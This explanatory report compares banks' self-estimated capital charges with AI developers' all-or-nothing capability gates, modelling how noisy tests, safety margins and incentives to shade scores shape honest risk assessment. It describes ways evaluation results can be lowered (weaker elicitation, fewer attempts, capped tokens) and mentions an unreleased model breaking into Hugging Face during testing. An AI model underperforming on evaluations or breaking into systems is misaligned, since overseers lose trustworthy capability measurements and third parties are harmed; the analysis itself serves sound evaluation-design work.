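# Continuous Capital Charges and All-or-Nothing Deployment Gates: How the Consequence of a Risk Self-Assessment Shapes Its Honesty and the Cost of Error

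## How a risk estimate becomes a consequence in banking and in AI

In a risk self-assessment, a firm measures the risk of its own activities, and its obligations depend on the result. Large banks and the developers of the most capable AI models both make these assessments. A bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, and the estimate helps set how much of its lending it must fund with shareholders' money. An AI developer tests whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, and the result helps decide what protections the model needs before release. Bank capital rules have relied on banks' own risk estimates since the 1990s, and AI developers started writing self-assessments into company policies in 2023.

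Suppose a bank lends $1 million to a company whose true probability of default (PD) within a year is 1%, but the bank estimates it at 0.9%. Under the international formula for corporate loans, assuming a maturity of two and a half years and a 45% loss if the company defaults, the bank must hold about $71,000 of capital against the loan instead of about $74,000. This error lowers the requirement by a little under 4%, and an error half as large would lower it by about half as much.

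Suppose an AI developer's model is just capable enough to give a science graduate serious help with a biological weapon, but testers conclude that it falls just short. Under a typical company policy, the developer can then leave out all the protections required at that threshold, rather than a small share of them. These might include filters that block dangerous conversations and tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to steal the model). Had the testers judged the model slightly more capable, the developer would have put all the protections in place, perhaps with a delay while engineers built them.

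### Bank capital and internal models

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, including profits it has kept, rather than from depositors and other lenders. (Some requirements also count certain long-term debt that absorbs losses.) A bank with $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 before depositors or the deposit insurer lose anything. Shareholders usually prefer the bank to have less capital, because the same profit on less of their own money is a higher return and, where governments insure deposits, someone else bears part of the loss if the bank fails. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

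A bank's minimum capital is a share of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which each loan counts for more or less than its face value depending on its risk. In the simpler version of the rules, regulators publish the weights. A loan to a company without a credit rating typically counts at 100%, so lending $1 million adds $1 million to the total and, at the basic 8% requirement, the bank needs $80,000 of capital for it.

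Banks with permission can instead use an internal model, their own statistical method for sorting borrowers into grades. The bank estimates a PD for each grade from its records of past defaults. In the basic variant, regulators fix most of the other inputs. In the advanced variant, the bank also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default and how much of that the bank will lose. These inputs go into a formula that banks cannot alter, written by the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors behind the international standards. The result is the capital charge, which is the amount of shareholders' funding the bank must hold against that exposure. In the example above, $74,000 corresponds to a risk weight of about 92%. Trading desks have a similar arrangement, which for many years was based on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated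 share of days, for example 1 in 100.

Supervisors approve the bank's model, but nobody outside the bank signs off on the probability of default (PD) that the bank assigns to a particular company. Supervisors check, among other things, that the PDs rest on at least five years of data, that the bank uses its ratings in lending decisions, and that a unit independent of the lending staff validates the results. Material changes to the model also need approval, and a supervisor who loses confidence in it can demand extra capital or withdraw permission to use it.

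### From capability tests to safeguards

Under a typical framework, an AI developer starts with capability evaluations. Staff and contractors give the model exams and simulated tasks, compare how well people do tasks with and without its help, and have specialists try to extract dangerous assistance. They then compare the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Senior people judge which side of the threshold the model is on, and the company releases it as it is, adds protections, or holds it back.

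Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintaining what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls against theft. The higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists (the policy gives hundreds as an example) whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as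 ASL-3 over a wider range of uses.

Anthropic lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry alongside these plans, but declines to commit to following them unilaterally. The difference is large at the higher biology threshold, where it recommends security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were closer to a strict go/no-go rule. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that structure in February 2026, citing the problem of pausing alone while competitors continue.

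Much now depends on the Risk Report, an assessment of the overall risk from Anthropic's models that the company publishes every three to six months. In it Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds, how much risk remains after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk. Internal specialists write the draft, and the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the argument on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is a chain of claims graded in words such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". These grades are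 much harder to check than a bank's PDs, which a supervisor can compare with later defaults, because they concern events that everyone hopes will never happen.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has stayed closer to the go/no-go form. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it chose to treat the product as High for biology and chemistry. This activated the associated safeguards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

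A Critical rating has not stopped OpenAI from releasing models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards for release. By November it had rated two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and it released both. The framework is also changing. OpenAI believes the framework no longer fits the systems it is building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), though it was still grading models by the framework's categories three months after that report.

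Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, has a similar structure. Its thresholds, called critical capability levels, cover risks including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The company runs early-warning evaluations meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold. Once a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and the company reviews it before an external launch.

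### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

None of these thresholds is a limit on risk in the engineering sense. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For AI, one might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In UK nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

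A capability threshold concerns only what the model can do. To get from there to risk, someone has to add how many people would want to misuse the model, how far the safeguards would stop them, and how much harm would follow. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the more principled of the two, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide anything alone. Their recommendation is that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. (They also discuss thresholds in computing power, such as the 10^25 operations at which the EU classifies a model as posing systemic risk. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, so they would use it only as a first filter.)

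A bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) is a risk estimate in their sense, and it feeds directly into the capital requirement. The Basel formula also contains something like a risk threshold, since the capital it requires is meant to cover a year's loan losses in all but one year out of a thousand. Bank regulators can work this way because loans default often enough to leave a record, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks.

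One objection to risk thresholds, listed by Koessler and colleagues, is that they may encourage artificially low risk estimates. Capability thresholds probably have the same problem. Underreporting here means any risk estimate lower than the evidence warrants, whether the firm lowers it deliberately or arrives at it through motivated choices of method. Capability testing involves many choices of method, and a model looks weaker if testers don't try hard to draw out its abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk of a substantial understatement was low, and nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate. But the omission shows that a capability score depends on how much effort the developer chooses to put into testing.

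### What legal force the frameworks have

These frameworks began as voluntary documents, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for later regulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates broadly similar duties from January 2027. Both laws let developers choose their own thresholds, so a company may be able to avoid a violation by publishing a weaker framework.

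The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must define in advance what level of systemic risk they accept, allow a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This release condition has some legal backing, although the developer still makes the first judgement. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic's chief executive wants more than this, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines US legislation that would combine risk assessment requirements with outside testing and auditing and with evaluators embedded in the companies.

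### Gates, notches and graduated obligations

A gate is a rule that permits an action if an estimate falls on one side of a line, and forbids it or attaches conditions if the estimate falls on the other. A notch is a point at which a tiny change in the measured quantity makes the obligation jump. Every gate creates a notch, but a notch can exist without a gate, as when a tax bill jumps at a certain income but no action is forbidden. A graduated obligation grows with measured risk, either in several steps or continuously. The capital charge on a loan grows continuously.

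Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how close an estimate can fall to a notch. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, for reasons plausibly related to AI doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted August Risk Report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet met the threshold. In November Anthropic determined that it had, based on what it expected from future models. That determination requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security projects, log AI development comprehensively, and get outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, among other things. It bans release only in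 particular competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

| | Bank with an internal model | AI developer with a safety framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit measured | Chance of default within a year, as a percentage | Whether a model has a dangerous ability, judged from many kinds of evidence |
| Number of decisions | Thousands or millions of loans | A few models a year, in a few risk areas each |
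| Form of consequence | Capital charge that moves by degrees | Safeguards, or a delay to release, that start at a threshold |
| Who decides | Bank estimates; regulators write the formula; supervisor approves the model | Developer tests, sets the threshold and judges the result; outsiders sometimes review |

### Where the contrast is less clean

Banks face gates as well. Unless regulators approve its internal model, a bank must use their risk weights, however good its own estimates are. The Basel standards also set a minimum capital ratio. A bank's highest-quality capital must equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, and a bank that falls below this can expect its supervisor to intervene. Between 4.5% and 7%, the bank must retain a share of its earnings that rises in steps from 40% to 60%, 80% and finally 100% as the ratio falls, which limits dividends and bonuses. Since PDs help determine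 the risk-weighted total, small errors across a whole loan book can push a bank below one of these thresholds. For example, a 2% rise in risk-weighted assets takes a bank with a ratio of 7.1% below 7%.

The charge is also less smooth than the opening example suggests. Banks assign PDs by grade, so a borrower's charge changes only when the borrower moves to another grade or the bank re-estimates the grade's PD. The charge on trading risk can also move in steps, because it includes a multiplier that depends on how often losses exceed the model's forecast. The latest Basel standards set a floor of 0.05% on the PD for companies, and they require a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the regulators' own weights would give, so a bank already at a floor gains nothing by lowering its estimates further.

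In AI, a risk estimate can have more than two possible consequences. OpenAI has High and Critical levels, and since August 2026 it has required a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at or above the capability of its Sol model. Constantin estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, and developers can stage access by releasing a model to a small group first. The amount of evidence a developer must produce can also increase gradually. For the risk that a misaligned model sabotages safety work, Anthropic recommends a safety argument that can start out fairly simple, based on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument must also include monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour.

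Companies also act before they reach a verdict, or without one. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, but that evidence, together with an incident in which one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, led it to pause about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, August 2026). Anthropic's policy allows it to pause whenever it sees fit, as the company made explicit in April. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

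So the difference between a continuous charge and a gate is one of degree, and two other differences in the table may matter as much. First, a bank's random errors on individual loans largely cancel out over a big portfolio, leaving mainly systematic errors, whereas an AI developer makes too few judgements a year for its random errors to cancel out. Second, a bank can argue with its supervisor about a probability of default but cannot rewrite the formula, whereas an AI developer can revise its own thresholds. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and it revised the definition of its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 and of its automated-research threshold in July. It gave reasons both times, and the new definitions may well be better. The changes needed approval from its board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not from an outside regulator.

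## What a small error costs under a charge and under a gate

### The charge on one loan

Scaled up to $100 million, the loan from the opening example needs about $7.4 million of capital at its true PD of 1%. If the bank puts the PD at 0.8%, understating the risk by a fifth, it needs about $6.8 million. Both figures come from the formula in the Basel Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based", the rulebook's name for the internal-model approach):

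$$K = \left[ LGD \times N\left( \frac{G(PD)}{\sqrt{1-R}} + \sqrt{\frac{R}{1-R}} \times G(0.999) \right) - PD \times LGD \right] \times \frac{1 + (M-2.5)\,b}{1 - 1.5\,b}$$

K is the capital charge as a share of the loan. LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults, here 45%. M is the maturity, here 2.5 years. N converts a position on the standard bell curve into the probability of landing at or below it, and G does the reverse.

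The part inside N replaces the ordinary PD with the PD in a terrible year. In the model, a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below a threshold, G(PD). For a PD of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Asset values depend partly on a factor common to all borrowers, roughly the state of the world economy, and partly on each company's own luck. R, the asset correlation, measures how closely a borrower follows the common factor. G(0.999) sets that factor to its level in the one-in-a-thousand year the charge is meant to cover. In such a year, a borrower with an ordinary PD of 1% has a 14% chance of defaulting.

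Multiplying by the LGD gives the loss in that year. The formula then subtracts PD × LGD, the loss in an average year, because banks are supposed to cover average losses out of provisions and interest income. The final fraction raises the charge for longer loans, which have more time to deteriorate. Two of the inputs themselves depend on the PD:

$$R = 0.12\,w + 0.24\,(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{1-e^{-50\,PD}}{1-e^{-50}}, \qquad b = (0.11852 - 0.05478 \ln PD)^2$$

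R falls from 24% for the safest borrowers towards 12% for the riskiest, since riskier companies tend to default for reasons of their own. (For companies with annual sales below €50 million, the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter on risk weights lowers R by up to 4 percentage points.)

| Step | PD of 1.0% | PD of 0.8% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset correlation R | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| PD in the terrible year | 14.0% | 12.6% |
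| Loss in that year, minus the average loss | 5.86% | 5.30% |
| Maturity multiplier | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| Capital charge | 7.39% | 6.79% |

The bank saves $592,000 of capital, or 8% of the charge, by understating the PD by 20%. *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a published table of the formula's results, gives risk weights of 92.32% at a PD of 1% and 82.78% at 0.75%, which correspond to charges of 7.39% and 6.62%. The 7.39% matches the charge in the first column, and the charge in the second column falls between the two. The 45% LGD is slightly out of date for this borrower. For banks that don't estimate LGD themselves, the latest version of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter on risk components prescribes 40% for unsecured senior loans to non-financial companies and 45% for those to financial firms. At 40%, every charge above shrinks by a ninth and the saving is $526,000.

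Understating the PD saves the most capital per percentage point on safe borrowers, where the curve is steepest. On a $100 million loan, cutting the reported PD from 0.10% to 0.05% saves $800,000 of capital, while a cut ten times as large, from 1.5% to 1.0%, saves only about $1.06 million. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this curvature to test for deliberate underreporting and finds the most where the curve is steepest.

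### From capital to a yearly cost

The bank can now raise the $592,000 from depositors or lenders instead of shareholders, so it gains only the difference between what the two kinds of funding cost. In a survey for the European Banking Authority's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026), about a third of banks put their cost of equity at 8% to 10% a year, and around 40% put it at 10% to 12%. At 10%, shareholders would want about $59,000 a year for providing $592,000. Assuming the replacement funding costs 3%, the bank's net gain is about $41,000 a year, or 0.04% of the loan. Tax would change this somewhat.

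That is a small reward for misreporting one borrower, but the bank can collect it on every loan the model covers. If the same bias affects $10 billion of similar loans, the bank saves $59 million of capital and roughly $4 million a year. A bank that aims to hold capital of 12% of its risk-weighted assets, rather than the basic 8%, saves 50% more. So a continuous charge can create a substantial incentive to understate risk, but it spreads that incentive over the whole book, and no single borrower's PD matters much.

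### A gate with a noisy test

Now suppose that an AI developer tests a model on some scale of dangerous capability. The model's true score is *s* and the threshold is *T*. The test is noisy, so the measured score follows a bell curve around *s* with standard deviation *d*, which means that about two thirds of measurements land within *d* points of the truth. If the developer declares the threshold crossed, it pays a cost *C* in safeguards, delay and lost sales. The probability that a model truly above the threshold passes as below it is

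$$P(\text{miss}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{s-T}{d}\right)$$

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as N in the loan formula. With *d* = 5, a model 2 points above the threshold passes as below it 34% of the time, and a model 10 points above does so 2% of the time.

Suppose the developer can also lower the score by one point, for example by putting slightly less effort into drawing out the model's abilities. For the model 2 points above, the chance of a miss rises from 34.5% to 42.1%, so the developer gains 7.6% of *C* on average. For the model 10 points above, the chance rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, an average gain of 1.3% of *C*. The next table repeats the calculation for a more precise test and a noisier one.

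| True distance above the threshold | Value of one point, *d* = 1 | Value of one point, *d* = 5 | Value of one point, *d* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 34% of *C* | 7.9% of *C* | 4.0% of *C* |
| 2 points | 14% of *C* | 7.6% of *C* | 3.9% of *C* |
| 10 points | almost nothing | 1.3% of *C* | 2.5% of *C* |

With a precise test, the incentive is very strong near the line and absent elsewhere. A developer whose model is 10 points over gains nothing from a one-point fudge. Noise in the test weakens the incentive near the line and extends it further out. The expected cost of the gate is *C* × Φ((*s* − *T*)/*d*), a smooth S-shaped curve. With *d* = 5, it climbs from 2% to 98% of *C* over 20 points, and at its steepest each point adds 8% of *C*. Before the test, the developer therefore faces something like a steep continuous charge confined to a narrow band.

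This smoothing disappears once the developer has seen the result. Shading the measured score by one point saves the whole of *C* if the score is half a point over the line, but nothing if it is 10 points over. So a developer that fixes its methods in advance faces the smooth curve, while one that can rerun a test, drop an odd result or reinterpret the score after seeing the result faces the original notch.

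For a sense of scale, take a purely illustrative *C* of $50 million. One point of shading is then worth $3.8 million to the developer whose model is 2 points over, and about $660,000 to the one whose model is 10 points over. The first figure is close to what the bank gains in a year by understating every PD in a $10 billion book by a fifth. The totals can therefore be similar, but the bank has to be wrong about thousands of borrowers in the same direction, and the developer only about one model. (Dividing the gate into several steps would put a smaller cost at each one.)

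### Thousands of loans and one release

Independent random errors largely cancel out across a loan book. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans of $1 million each, all with a true PD of 1%, and it misjudges each PD independently by a fifth, half of them upwards and half downwards. The charge on a typical loan is then wrong by about 7%, but the random error in the total requirement of $739 million is only about 0.07%, or half a million dollars.

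The errors don't cancel completely, though. The curve flattens as the PD rises, so an overestimate adds less capital than an equal underestimate removes. A PD of 1.2% gives a charge of 7.87%, and averaging this with the 6.79% at 0.8% gives 7.33% instead of 7.39%. The bank in the example is about $5.5 million short even though its PDs are right on average. The shortfall is ten times the random error but still under 1% of the requirement.

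A shared bias is much worse. If the bank understates all 10,000 PDs by a fifth, it is $59 million short, and the shortfall stays at 8% even if it adds more loans of the same kind. Because banks set PDs by grade, an error in a grade's PD also affects every loan in that grade. Errors therefore offset each other when the bank puts companies in the wrong grades, but much less when it misjudges how often a grade defaults.

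A developer deciding on one release can average results only by repeating the test. If the runs are independent, 25 of them cut *d* from 5 to 1, and the chance of missing the model 2 points above the threshold falls from 34% to 2%. But repetition doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share, such as one caused by poor prompts or too small a computing budget, and it can make a miss more likely. If every run scores the model 5 points too low, a single run with *d* = 5 misses it 73% of the time, and the average of 25 runs misses it 99.9% of the time.

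### Two results from a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers measure how well someone can attack it. "The Last Ones", a range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the published results. No model had completed the whole attack before 2026. Two models released in April 2026 completed it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

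Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, was probably stronger on this task than the model that succeeded in 2 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to be confident of it. The exact 95% intervals, which contain the true success rates reasonably compatible with each result, run from 26% to 88% for 6 in 10 and from 3% to 56% for 2 in 10. They overlap between 26% and 56%, but this doesn't prove that the models are equally capable. A direct comparison is a better test, and it shows that if both models had the same true rate, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 17% of the time.

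Repeat testing also changed the results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts rather than 2. The 6 in 10 for Mythos Preview came from a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), while an earlier AISI report gave 3 in 10. Some of that rise may be real improvement between checkpoints, and some may be luck.

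These results also show that the *d* of 5 points in the gate model may be optimistic. If the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed, ten attempts give a standard deviation of about 13 points for a model with a true success rate of 20%, and 15 points for one with a true rate of 60%. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 points takes roughly 65 to 100 attempts.

The budget for each attempt biases all the results downward. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on its ranges and thinks that models would probably do better with more. On a separate set of shorter tasks, it capped models at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The results can still be used to track a trend because the cap applies to every model, but it makes each model more likely to be judged below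 a fixed threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for this kind of test. Stronger safeguards would start once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, meaning the lower end of the exact interval is above zero. In practice the first success triggers the rule, because a single success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at 0.25%. The verdict therefore still depends on one noisy draw, which they chose the lower end to avoid. A model that truly completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all fifty if it is given fifty. A developer that wanted to stay below the line could run fewer attempts or allow fewer tokens. To guard against this, the proposal fixes the number of attempts, the token budget and the testing software in advance, which is probably its most important feature.

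### Who bears the cost of an error

The $592,000 and *C* are costs to the firm, and the harm an error does to others can be much larger or smaller. Suppose a bank holds only the minimum capital and understates every PD by a fifth, as in the $10 billion book. Under the formula's assumptions, the chance that a year's losses exceed its capital and provisions rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 700. In nearly every year this makes no visible difference, and the bank keeps its few million dollars. In the rare bad year, depositors, the deposit insurer or taxpayers bear part of the loss.

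For AI, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm to society directly. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. Under their central assumptions, keeping the additional harm from a model at the level of Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows. This implies that a public release would cause around $67 billion of additional harm a year. That figure depends on parameters they chose for illustration, and it scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even if the figure is ten times too high, the harm is likely to exceed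 what most developers would lose by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The developer would bear some of the harm through lawsuits and lost trust, but most of it would fall on the victims of attacks.

The developer's cost jumps by *C* at the threshold, but the harm does not. A model one point above the line is barely more dangerous than a model one point below, which the rule allows to be deployed without safeguards. Near misses are the most likely errors and individually the least harmful. With *d* = 5, the gate misses a model 2 points over the line about 15 times as often as one 10 points over. If harm rises more than 15-fold between those two scores, the rare large misses matter more for society, even though the incentive to shade is strongest close to the line.

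### Safety margins

One way to miss fewer dangerous models is to act before the measured score reaches the threshold. With a margin of *m* points, the developer treats the threshold as crossed once the measured score exceeds *T* − *m*. The price is more false alarms, in which the developer pays for safeguards that the model doesn't need. With *d* = 5, the trade looks like this:

| Margin | Misses a model 2 points above | Misses a model 10 points above | False alarm for a model 2 points below | False alarm for a model 10 points below |
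| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 34% | 2% | 34% | 2% |
| 5 points | 8% | 0.1% | 73% | 16% |
| 10 points | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 95% | 50% |

The best margin depends on how the net harm from a missed danger, *H*, compares with the cost of a false alarm, *C*. If all true scores are equally likely beforehand, the margin that minimises the expected loss is *d* × G(*H*/(*H* + *C*)), where G is the function from the loan formula. This margin is 6.4 points if *H* is 9 times *C*, and 11.6 points if *H* is 99 times *C*. Halving the noise halves the margin, so better tests save developers money as well as catching more dangerous models. A developer that expects to bear harm worth only a ninth of *C* would do best with a margin of minus 6.4 points, which means acting only when the score is well past the threshold. This makes it hard to leave the choice of margin to the developer.

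A margin also changes which developers are most tempted to shade their scores. With a 5-point margin, one point of shading is worth 3.4% of *C* to the developer whose model is 2 points above the threshold, down from 7.6%. The temptation is now strongest for developers whose models are 5 points below the threshold, where successful shading does less damage. However, a developer that shades its scores by 5 points cancels the margin.

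When a test consists of a few attempts, the margin depends on which end of the interval the rule uses. If the threshold were a 40% completion rate on the cyber range, the raw results would put GPT-5.5, at 2 in 10, below it and Mythos Preview, at 6 in 10, above it. A rule based on the upper end of the interval would put both models above the threshold, and a rule based on the lower end would put both below it. Using the upper end is more cautious and rewards more testing. If GPT-5.5 succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts, its interval would run from 13% to 29%, and it would count as below the threshold. Using the lower end rewards a developer with a dangerous model for testing less.

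The bank capital formula includes a safety margin. The Basel Committee set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to protect against errors in banks' own estimates. At 99.5%, with everything else unchanged, the charge on the example loan would be about 4.6% instead of 7.4%. That margin makes every loan somewhat more expensive to fund, whereas a margin on a gate requires full safeguards for some models that don't need them and doesn't affect the rest.

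## Economic theory on charges, limits and self-reported risk

### A price or a limit

Economists have argued since the 1970s about when a regulator should put a price on harm and when it should set a limit. Most of that work concerns pollution, where a tax per tonne corresponds to the capital charge and an emissions limit to the gate. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) assumes that the regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs a firm to cut pollution and must commit in advance to a single number, either a price or a required cut. Under a price, the firm keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost more than the price, so the regulator can predict the cost of the last tonne but not the total cut. Under a limit, the regulator knows the total cut but not what it will cost.

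Suppose a regulator expects the hundredth tonne of emissions a factory cuts to cost $100 and prevent $100 of harm, so its best guess is that the factory should cut 100 tonnes. Each further tonne costs $1 more to cut than the last, and the cost of every tonne is equally likely to be $20 higher or $20 lower than expected. At a price of $100 per tonne, the factory cuts 80 tonnes if costs are high and 120 if they are low. Under a limit, it cuts 100 either way. The table gives the average loss compared with what a fully informed regulator would have chosen.

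| How fast marginal harm changes | Price of $100 a tonne | Required cut of 100 tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 cents per tonne | $10 | $160 |
| $4 per tonne | $640 | $40 |

When each tonne does about the same harm, the exact amount of pollution hardly matters, and it is better to let the factory respond to its own costs. When harm rises steeply, missing the target is expensive and the limit wins. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a limit is

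$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(c-h)}{2c^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of the cost uncertainty (here 20², or 400), *c* is how steeply marginal cost rises and *h* is how steeply marginal harm rises. (Weitzman wrote it with the second derivatives of costs and benefits.) It gives +$150 for the first row and −$600 for the second, the same as the differences in the table. The risks are also lopsided. However flat or steep the harm is, the limit in this example never loses more than $200 on average, whereas the loss from the price grows without bound as *h* rises. Weitzman noticed this asymmetry and thought it would often make cautious planners prefer limits.

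For a gate on AI models, the argument therefore depends on whether the harm curve bends sharply near the threshold. Weitzman's examples of such bends include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's attack. A model that lets novices build a weapon they otherwise couldn't might be another. Cyberattacks seem to fit less well, at least on the previous section's estimate, in which harm grows in proportion to the chance that an attack succeeds.

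Two of Weitzman's extensions also tend to favour limits over prices for AI. First, a price works less well than a limit when costs and harms tend to be high together, because the firm then cuts least when cutting matters most. This seems likely for AI, since a more capable model is both more profitable to release and more dangerous. Second, a price works better when many firms have unrelated costs, but AI has only a handful of developers, and they use similar technology.

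### Charges shaped like the harm

The comparison so far is between a limit and a single fixed price, but Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that a regulator need not choose between them. It can publish a schedule on which the charge for each extra tonne equals the harm that tonne does. In the steep case above, a factory with high costs would then cut 96 tonnes, where cutting the next tonne would cost $116 and prevent $116 of harm. A factory with low costs would cut 104 tonnes, where both figures are $84. The loss is zero in both cases, and the regulator never needs to learn the factory's costs. They see a limit as a badly shaped schedule, with a charge of zero up to the line and an infinite charge beyond it.

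Uncertainty about the harm doesn't make a limit better than a charge either. Kaplow and Shavell imagine a benevolent dictator who knows the firm's costs but not the true harm. The dictator would minimise the cost of control plus the expected harm. A firm charged for the expected harm minimises the same sum, so it makes the same choice.

Weitzman considered schedules but set them aside as too complicated to write and understand, though he conceded that there was no principled reason to look only at single prices and limits. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already read their income tax from a table. Banks also face such a schedule in the Basel formula, although it tracks the capital needed to absorb losses rather than the harm a failure would do to others.

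The reply depends on the state being able to observe the quantity it charges for, which Kaplow and Shavell assume. They also leave out administrative costs and politics. In *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, Shavell is more guarded about taxes. He notes that they give poor incentives when the state can't practically include every relevant factor in them, and that this would be typical. He offers this as part of the explanation for why corrective taxes are rare outside pollution.

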